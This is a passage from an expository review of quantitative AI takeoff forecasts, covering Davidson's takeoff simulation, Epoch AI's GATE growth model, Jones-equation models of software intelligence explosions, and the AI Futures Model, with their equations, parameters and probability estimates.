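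Davidson's own estimates are more spread out than the model's. He gives more weight to takeoffs of under a year because AI might improve in a sudden jump, whereas the model assumes steady improvement. He also expects most takeoffs to take about 30% longer than in the model. The model leaves out delays in putting AI to work and in moving people to new tasks, as well as the work of gathering training data.

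### The settings that matter most

Davidson varied each setting from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. These had the largest effects on takeoff speed, in descending order:

1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much researchers lose by working in parallel, since twice as many people do not make progress twice as fast.
4. The returns to software research.
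5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking longer about each problem.

Epoch AI calls this sensitivity analysis superficial, and changing one setting at a time can miss important combinations. Still, the two settings that affect the results most also have the weakest evidence. The equations for research and automation are fairly standard economics, but the length of takeoff depends heavily on guesses about how much training AI would need.

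The training requirement has a large effect on takeoff because it affects both the size of the gap and how fast companies can cross it. If AGI is easy to train, the gap cannot be very large. The largest training run will also still use a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches 20%, so companies can cross much of the gap by increasing that share. When Davidson reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

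If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI reaches 20% and starts speeding up research earlier.

AI took decades to progress through the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts, which is some reason to expect a slower takeoff than in Davidson's model, where AI does so across most of the economy in under ten years. Davidson regards the question as unresolved, but replies that investment in AI for those games grew more slowly and that AI was not speeding up its own development. The range that matters for his model is also narrower, since it covers people who are paid for their work and leaves out beginners.

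### After full automation

Davidson designed the simulation to cover the approach to AGI because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin then. It has no milestone for superintelligence, and its scale of automation stops at 100%. The closest substitute in the *Takeoff speeds report* is when the world can run 10 billion AGIs, which typically comes less than two years after the first AGI.

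Davidson's best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. By the time anyone trains AGI, there should be enough computing power to run enough copies to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so the next doubling might take a month or less. A one-year doubling time is faster than the 2.5-year doubling time behind the model's software settings, but the simulation also speeds up before AGI. One year before full automation, the median doubling time for software is about ten weeks.

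Davidson thought there was about a 65% chance that a software intelligence explosion, which he called a software-only singularity, would follow. If it happened, his median guess was that it would add two to three orders of magnitude of effective compute before returns fell too far. With his default r of 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the whole increase takes five to six months. That calculation leaves out slow experiments and months-long training runs, which Davidson lists as possible obstacles. His later work with Houlden, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

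### The forecast with newer data

The model's default settings predate its publication in June 2023. According to the AI Futures Project, the model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's published median was 2043, not 2040. The difference may come from letting AI make up for less training by thinking longer, which makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

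The AI Futures Project does not give a new length for takeoff, but faster progress should shorten it. In the simple calculation without automation, using the nine-month doubling time from Cunningham and colleagues' GPT-2 figure raises the growth of effective compute from 0.5 to nearly 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Crossing the default gap then takes about five years instead of eight.

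## Epoch AI's GATE model of growth and automation

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), an imagined "social planner" anticipates what automation will be worth and decides each year how much of the world's output to spend on AI. In Davidson's simulation, AI investment follows a preset rule instead. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *GATE*, which Epoch published with an online version of the model that lets users change the settings and compare scenarios.

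GATE is mainly a model of economic growth. Its nearest equivalent to a takeoff is the period in which the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 100%. These tasks include physical work, which Davidson leaves out. The model has no stage for superintelligence.

### From spending to effective compute

The planner can spend money on AI in three ways: on chips (along with the factories and data centres behind them), on research into better chips, and on research into better software. Software research follows this equation:

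g(S) = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

- S is software efficiency relative to 2025, and g(S) is its growth rate.
- I is annual spending on software research.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra spending helps. At the paper's value of 0.14, doubling the budget raises the growth rate by only 10%.
- φ (phi) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0.32, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 20%.
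- θ (theta) is a constant that makes growth start at about 70% a year.
- Λ falls from 1 to 0 as software nears a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

Hardware research follows an equation of the same form.

The ratio λ/φ is the return to research, r, with effort measured in money. Epoch AI's online documentation gives 1.25 for software, the same as Davidson's value, but the paper's separate values for λ and φ give 0.44. The paper's ratio is lower because Erdil and colleagues multiply λ by 0.35 but leave φ unchanged. They reduce λ because doubling the money spent on research does not double the labour. It is unclear which ratio the published simulations use, although Epoch counts the returns to research among the settings that matter most.

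Chips get more expensive the faster the planner adds them. At the default settings, each new chip costs 1.3 times as much as it would without supply bottlenecks if the planner adds a tenth of the existing stock in a year, and ten times as much if the planner doubles the stock. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Effective compute counts the whole stock of chips, not only those used for training. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs only improve new purchases.

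### The automation rule

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do:

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × log(C/C0) / log(T/C0)

- f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f0 is its starting value of 10%.
- C is the effective compute of the largest training run, increased to allow for AI that thinks longer about each task.
- C0 is the level of C at which f starts to rise. Below it, f stays at f0.
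- T is the level at which AI can do everything. Above it, f stays at 100%.

The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, from the same Cotra report that Davidson used. C0 is about 10^30.5, so the gap is about six orders of magnitude, and every tenfold increase in C adds 15 percentage points to f. Raising f from 20% to 100% takes more than five orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's default of four. Erdil and colleagues chose C0 by assuming that substantial automation would begin after training compute had grown at recent rates for another decade, and they call the evidence for this weak.

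Longer thinking can replace some training. By default, using 100,000 times as much compute to run a model, which is the maximum allowed, has the same effect on C as training it with about 300 times as much. If a task needs ten times as much training compute as the largest run has used, AI needs 100 times the usual running compute to do it.

Even without that penalty, the compute needed to match one human worker for a year ranges from 10^15 FLOP on the easiest task to 10^24 on the hardest. Erdil and colleagues estimate that about 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would have supported only 10,000 "digital workers" on the hardest task, even if AI had been able to do it. How much work AI does therefore depends on the compute left over for running it, as well as on f, which measures what AI is able to do.

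### Output and the planner's choice

GATE combines the labour of people and AI across all tasks, then combines the result with capital:

W = [∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with i running from 0 to 1

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

L_i and N_i are the numbers of human and digital workers on task i, where i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. N_i is zero for any task that AI cannot do. W is the combined labour. The bottleneck parameter ρ is −0.65 by default, which makes bottlenecks slightly stronger than in Davidson's model.

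Y is world output. K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and its exponent α is 0.35, so doubling K alone raises output by 27%. F is inputs in fixed supply, such as land, but its exponent μ is zero by default, so F has no effect on output. A is the general level of technology, which stays constant, so AI can raise output only by adding labour and making more investment possible.

As in Davidson's model, partial automation can raise output only by a limited amount, even with unlimited AI labour. If people move freely between tasks and K stays fixed, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f)^1.65, which is 3.1 when f is one half. At full automation the limit disappears, because the planner can build more labour of every kind.

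The planner tries to maximise the well-being people get from consumption over time. Future well-being is discounted by 5% a year, and extra consumption is worth less to people who are already rich. If consumption per person has grown tenfold, another dollar adds only about 1/28 as much well-being as it does today. Both assumptions make the planner less willing to give up consumption now for a much richer future. By default, however, the planner knows exactly how much compute automation will take and that every task can be automated.

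Suppose the planner learns that full automation needs less compute than expected. The higher return then works through the model as follows:

1. A dollar spent on AI now brings more consumption later, so the planner cuts present consumption and ordinary investment to buy more chips and research.
2. The stock of chips grows, although rising costs absorb part of the money. Research makes new chips cheaper and all chips more productive, so effective compute rises.
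3. The planner puts part of this compute into training, which raises C and therefore f.
4. The rest runs digital workers on the tasks that AI can now do. People move to the other tasks, and W increases.
5. Output rises, and the planner invests some of the increase in more chips, research and ordinary capital.

The investment comes well before the payoff. In the early years the planner is paying for automation that has not yet produced much.

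### The default results

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), two of the model's developers report that, under default settings, the model's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. World output then grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely to be correct. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

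Three months earlier, Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) put growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, with the largest gains spread over roughly a decade. In the simulations, effective compute grew enough to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research.

The limit on partial automation helps explain how growth can be so fast when people still do most tasks. As f goes from 10% to 30%, the limit rises by about half. Even with fixed capital, that increase allows growth of about 23% a year if it takes two years, but only 4% a year if it takes ten. The growth rate at 30% automation therefore depends heavily on how quickly automation reaches that level, which happens fast in GATE because the planner invests so much.

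### Three ways to slow the model down

Epoch built three optional add-ons to make the results less extreme. The first, the "R&D wedge", accounts for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research, since competitors can copy it. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, which makes the planner treat each dollar of research as if it were ten cents. This barely changed investment in 2025, probably in part because research responds weakly to spending. With λ at 0.14, a tenfold cut in spending slows research by only 28%. The wedge also doesn't change the return on buying chips.

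The second makes investors uncertain how much work AI will ever be able to do. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner believes automation is equally likely to stop at 30% of tasks or to reach all of them. With the wedge, this reduced AI investment in 2025 from 24% to around 15% of world output. But the uncertainty ends once AI passes 30% of tasks, because the planner then knows that full automation is possible.

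The third add-on prevents people from changing tasks at all. If AI can do half of all tasks and capital is fixed, output can then grow by a factor of at most 2, rather than 3.1. Erdil and colleagues regard this as the worst case, and free movement between tasks as optimistic.

| Scenario | AI investment in 2025, share of world output | Annual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% | Over 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks; over 30% at 50–70% |
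| R&D wedge | Almost unchanged | – |
| R&D wedge and investor uncertainty | About 15% | – |
| All three add-ons | – | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks; over 30% around full automation |

A dash marks figures that Potlogea and Ho do not give. They compare the 12% to the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. The return to explosive growth near full automation is less convincing, because Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to predict poorly near and beyond that point. After full automation, for example, the planner stops training AI, because training in GATE is useful mainly for automating more tasks.

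### What Epoch concluded

Potlogea and Ho drew two qualitative lessons. The Baumol effect, in which tasks that only people can do hold back growth, was weaker than they had expected. Even bottlenecks much stronger than the default usually did not prevent a large acceleration.

The other lesson is that far greater investment in AI could be justified. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would direct much of that to AI. The $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres is only about 1% of one year's earnings.

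The planner spends roughly 80 times as much as actual investors, whose spending on AI chips and research at the start of the simulation adds up to about $305 billion by Epoch's estimates. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap, or be reluctant to bet on something so unfamiliar. They also accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong, and they could not identify the main cause of the gap. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI might do.

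That inference is fairly weak. GATE's figure for investment at the start of 2025 is one of its few results that anyone can already check, and it is wrong by a large factor. That investment also drives the model's early growth. GATE is better evidence that a few bottlenecks are not enough to rule out explosive growth than it is for any particular date or growth rate.

In its guide to the online version, Epoch AI similarly says that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. Users who get a strange result can check it by changing the settings slightly and seeing whether it persists, because the software that searches for the planner's best choices can fail. In a later article, Epoch AI called this software clunky and noted that the model has more than forty parameters and that the add-ons can make it especially unstable.

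### Objections from both sides

Many economists expect much smaller effects. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. They list three objections from sceptics. First, new technology takes time to spread through an economy. Second, physical work requires robots, whereas GATE lets software replace people at every task. Third, companies with market power may supply less AI labour than the planner would, which would reduce growth.

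Potlogea and Ho mainly reply that other critics find GATE too cautious, for instance because it leaves out any effect of AI on research outside AI. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either way. But errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are about the same size, and nobody has measured these errors. Potlogea and Ho also point out that they tested several of the sceptics' objections with the add-ons, and that adding bottlenecks until growth looked normal would mean choosing the answer in advance. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not address the need for robots.

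Erdil and colleagues note that GATE ignores possible shortages of training data, which could delay automation. They also cite research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs above roughly 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even with software at its ceiling and the longest useful thinking time, full automation in GATE takes about 10^30 FLOP of physical computation, which is within that range.

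AI researchers who find the model too cautious mostly object that it has no software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE cannot produce one as usually described. In GATE, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year. Research progress depends on spending, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. The equations do not separately model AI systems doing AI research, the process at the centre of AI 2027.

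## Growth equations for AI software research

Growth-equation models leave out the wider economy. They start at the point when AI has already taken over AI research, and they assume a fixed stock of chips. Their central equation comes from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The Jones equation with AI as the researcher

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers adapt Jones's equation to AI. For software, it gives this growth rate:

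g(S) = δ × L^λ × S^(−β)

S is again software efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. GATE's equation for software research has the same form, with money in place of L and φ (phi) in place of β.

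If L stays the same, growth slows as S rises. Jones argued that economic growth had stayed steady because the population kept growing, and the number of researchers grew with it.

When AI does the research, better software increases the number of researchers directly, because the same chips can run more copies. If C is the amount of compute and AI does all the work, then L = C × S, and the equation becomes:

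g(S) = δ × C^λ × S^(λ − β)

C is fixed, so growth speeds up as S rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. As in GATE, the return to research, r, is the ratio of the two exponents, here λ/β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1.

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which gives the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings:

b = 2^(β − λ) = 2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

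The simpler formula, b = 2^(1/r − 1), assumes that λ is 1. For a given r, a lower λ doesn't change whether progress accelerates, but it makes the acceleration more gradual. At r = 1.2, b is 0.89 if λ is 1 and 0.97 if λ is 0.3. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 6.3 months with λ at 1 and 8.6 months with λ at 0.3.

### Whether automated research would accelerate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply the condition on r in their March 2025 report for Forethought, which also contains the toy model of AI researchers writing papers. They consider what happens after a company develops "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA), which can do everything the company's remote research staff do.

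Eth and Davidson expect an immediate jump in the speed of software progress. In early 2025, the computing power used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They roughly guess that this many extra researchers would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two. The jump could be smaller at first, because early systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

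Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in several kinds of software that r is about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments. Since that range includes values above and below 1, they conclude that an explosion is fairly likely but far from certain.

Progress could be fast even without an explosion. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this gain may be similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from new hardware. If r is instead 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

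They also argue that an explosion is more likely if automation comes soon. The return to research must fall to zero by the time software reaches its physical limits, and early automation leaves more room for improvement before then.

### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Tom Houlden's August 2025 paper for Forethought forecasts how fast progress goes and when it stops, not just whether it accelerates. They define ASARA more exactly, as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's compute stays constant and that the company never pauses for safety checks or to let people understand what the AI is doing.

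Their version of the Jones equation replaces L with a combination of labour and experiment compute, L^α × C^(1 − α). By default α is 0.5, so doubling labour alone raises this combined input by 41%. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, so more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. This assumption is disputed. With λ at 0.6, the exponent on labour becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. With β at 0.25, r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

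**The initial speed-up.** Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers suggested 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. Their equation gives about 15. In it, 30 times as many researchers contribute a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed helps more because it does not add to the duplication of work. They chose a median below all these estimates because earlier AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

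**The return to research.** Their estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and goes through five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure: efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI smarter, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after the main training, for example from better prompts and tools | 4 |
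| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out, so the result is sensitive to each. Without the adjustment for larger computers, it would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and give equal probability to equal percentage changes within it. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, so their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates follows directly from the range they chose.

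They guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after ASARA before reaching its limit. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

The simulation then works as follows:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of software by the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time at three months, because they count one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of useful AI labour. At the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days.
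2. Double the software and add the time this took.
3. Use r and the exponent on labour to calculate how long the next doubling will take.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limit, and return to step 2.

They repeated this for many random draws of the inputs, including a labour exponent between 0.15 and 0.6. The table compares their results with a simpler calculation in which the initial speed-up stays constant indefinitely. A year of progress means the combined gains from software and compute in a typical recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

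| Progress | Time taken | Simulated probability | Probability at a constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities are almost the same in both columns, so they depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters much more for the chance of a very fast burst. With every input at its median, progress peaks at about ten times the recent software pace, because r falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. Software then makes a little over four years of progress in the first year, compared with exactly four at a constant speed-up.

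Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best and median experts. To count as a superintelligent AI researcher in AI 2027, an AI has to surpass the best human by only twice that gap, though the two comparisons may use different groups of humans.

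By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance that the explosion is faster than AI 2027's median. A lower starting speed probably doesn't explain the low chance, because their median speed-up from ASARA is 8, and the AI 2027 milestone they consider closest to ASARA, the superhuman coder, has a multiplier of 5.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI's contribution grows over five years before it reaches ASARA's level. This raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%, probably because this version starts with a median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement. They advise taking at most one significant figure of any result seriously, and they consider their guess at the distance to the limit especially uncertain.

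### The time needed to retrain

In the basic equations, a better algorithm makes the AI researchers more productive immediately. In practice, many algorithms help only after the company has trained a new model, which takes about three months.

Davidson examines this objection in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimates that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

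Retraining has a larger effect on more extreme scenarios. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means that software must double twice for the pace to double once. The argument also assumes that training can be spread across enough chips at once to shorten the run. When Davidson and Houlden added the retraining rule to their simulation, none of the four probabilities changed by more than two percentage points.

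Davidson's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. In its scenario, a company has just used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all of the company's research. The company then uses half of that computing power to look for better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. In the case without retraining, all of the computing power goes into the search, and each discovery takes effect at once. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

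| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 30-day run | With retraining, after a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(A dash means the note gives no figure.) Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long in the spreadsheet, instead of 20% longer. The estimates differ because the spreadsheet has AI take over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The 20% estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as AI gradually sped up research. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay after a sudden breakthrough than after a gradual one.

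Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or AI can improve a lot without retraining, for instance through better tools or by running more efficiently. The spreadsheet may understate the delay because, in it, the company builds on its existing model and keeps the first 100 days of training. Training a model from scratch would mean repeating that work.

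A shortage of good training data could cause a further delay. Companies now get much of their best data from people, including expert demonstrations and exercises based on software that people wrote. AI that has surpassed those experts would have to create better data itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this will slow progress but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, can already produce better data than people do.

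### Feedback that takes time

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord argues that this kind of growth depends on how quickly the "generation time" shrinks, which is his term for the time AI needs to produce an improvement and use it in further research.

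Continuous equations such as Jones's do not distinguish between a round that brings a larger improvement and a round that takes less time. Ord treats the rounds separately. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Growth can become infinite in finite time only under two conditions:

- The rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited time.
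- The improvements must add up without limit. They can get smaller each time, as long as they do not shrink too quickly.

Even a very large improvement per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Growth can still be faster than exponential in that case, and Ord considers this kind of explosion more likely.

He also shows that even continuous equations allow growth of this kind. In the Jones equation with AI labour, software reaches infinity in finite time whenever r is above 1. But if the amount software improves per unit of time is proportional to S × log(S), growth keeps accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose, because researchers learn from one another. So a company whose AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be accelerating,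 but its AI would not necessarily reach infinity in finite time.

Few people in the field expect progress to literally reach infinity, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation already includes a limit on software. Ord's more practical point is that the generation time probably has a minimum, which could end the acceleration long before software reaches its limit. AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. He suggests that an explosion might begin at today's human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and then level off.

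This objection applies to Davidson's 20% estimate for retraining, because the estimate assumes that a company can halve its training time whenever the pace of research doubles. A minimum training time would matter little in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where the pace rises by only about 30% and training runs need to be about a quarter shorter. It would matter much more in the rare cases where ten years of progress take four months.

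Ord also warns against relying too much on measurements of r. A value above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall at higher levels of capability, or the generation time could stop shrinking. The equations also describe growth in efficiency rather than intelligence. Even with unlimited effective compute, current training methods might not produce AI that excels at tasks whose answers nobody can reliably grade. But AI researchers could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient, so Ord regards the efficiency equations as something of a lower bound.

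He does not find a lack of acceleration reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and that speed-up never grew, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

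## The AI Futures Model of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate forecasts for timelines and takeoff with a single simulation. The AI Futures Model keeps the milestones but drops the guesses about how long people alone would need to get from one to the next. It instead calculates the pace of progress from an equation for research productivity similar to Davidson's and Forethought's. The simulation begins in the 2010s, so the AI Futures Project can estimate some of its parameters from past progress.

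### From experiments to better software

The model divides AI research into coding, which covers everything needed to carry out experiments, and research taste, which covers choosing experiments and directions and learning from the results. The simulation repeats five steps:

1. Combine the coding labour of people and AI. AI can do more coding tasks as effective compute grows, but the tasks that still need people hold back the total.
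2. Combine coding labour with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company can do.
3. Multiply throughput by research taste to get research effort. If taste becomes five times better, the company gets five times as much value from the same experiments.
4. Add this effort to the cumulative total and raise software efficiency accordingly.
5. Multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, which determines how good AI is at coding and research taste in the next round.

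Two equations cover steps 2 to 4:

X = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

g(S) = T × X × S^(−β)

X is experiment throughput. C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and α (alpha) sets their relative weight. T is research taste, and S, g(S) and β mean the same as in the Jones equation.

The bottleneck parameter ρ is about −0.155 in the median case, compared with Davidson's −0.5. Experiment compute is therefore a milder bottleneck than in his model, but it still limits how much coding alone can speed up research. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast. Research taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so a shortage of chips does not limit taste in the same way, although taste must eventually reach a ceiling too. Lifland therefore expects any very fast explosion to come mostly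 from taste.

The company's stock of chips also keeps growing, unlike in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. But this growth follows a projected path, and AI in the model does not help design or manufacture chips. Lifland expects growth in computing power to slow considerably in the 2030s, so new hardware would help less if automation came later.

### The three stages

The same equations apply throughout, but different parts matter at different times. Until AI can do all of a company's coding, the main question is how much effective compute that will take. The December version estimated this with data from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR's time horizon is the length of coding task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters guess what time horizon an automated coder would need, then estimate the effective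 compute at which AI will reach it.

They expect each doubling of the time horizon to require less additional progress than the last. They reason that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. With a steady exponential trend instead and his other settings unchanged, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034.

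An automated coder must be able to replace the company's human coders using 5% of the company's computing power. The second stage runs from the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which must also match the company's best researcher in taste, using 1% of the computing power. The model drops AI 2027's requirement that this AI be 30 times faster and more numerous. The stage is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if the automated coder already has good taste, or if its taste improves quickly. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the benefit is small until its taste surpasses that of most of the staff.

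In the last stage, people no longer contribute to the research and AI improves itself. Some simulations go from there to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stops accelerating and further gains require more chips. The model calculates research ability in detail but converts it into general ability only roughly, so its dates for superintelligence are less reliable than its dates for automated research.

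### Whether better taste is enough

In the fastest takeoffs, each doubling of research speed usually takes less time than the last because of taste alone. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". To test for it, the authors assume that AI does all the research and that neither computing power nor coding improves any further. They also ignore any ceiling on taste. The result depends on two numbers, which Lifland explains on AXRP:

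- β is the difficulty of improving software. A tenfold gain in efficiency requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 10^β.
- M is the improvement in taste. The same tenfold gain in efficiency makes research taste 10^M times as good.

Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. In the median case with Lifland's parameters, β is 0.315 and M is 0.248. A tenfold gain in software efficiency then requires slightly more than a doubling of cumulative effort but makes taste only about 1.8 times as good, so taste improves too slowly for progress to accelerate.

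The ratio M/β is the return to research, r, with the speed of research as the output. It is 0.79 here, so the doubling ratio is:

b = 2^(β/M − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Software efficiency has to double about four times for research speed to double once. Each doubling of efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the last, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last.

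M combines two estimates, so b depends on three parameters. The first is the ratio between the taste of a company's best and median researchers, which comes mostly from surveys. The second is how quickly AI moves through that human range. Nobody had published measurements of this for research taste, so the forecasters used how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other fields. The third is β, which they chose to fit the history of AI progress since the 2010s.

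The uncertainty in these estimates matters more than the median. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, b is below 1 and progress accelerates through taste alone. In 17%, b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

### How long the simulated takeoffs last

The new model's median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is well above AI 2027's figure of about a year, but the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least that fast. Taste alone also produces acceleration in 38% of simulations, but the match is a coincidence. Growth in chips and further improvements in coding also contribute to the full takeoff, so it is faster than in AI 2027 for a given b.

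More chips also make very slow takeoffs less likely than in AI 2027, because the added computing power can eventually make up for poor returns to software research. The AI Futures Project describes its new distribution as less "binary", with less probability on both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

Lifland adjusts the results to allow for what the model leaves out. The table covers the period from automated coder to superintelligence.

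| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He makes the larger adjustment at three years because AI could by then be helping to design and build chips and expand the rest of the economy. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour would shift to research that needs less computing power. He thinks unknown flaws in the model would probably make the true takeoff slower, but he gives more weight to these reasons for a faster one.

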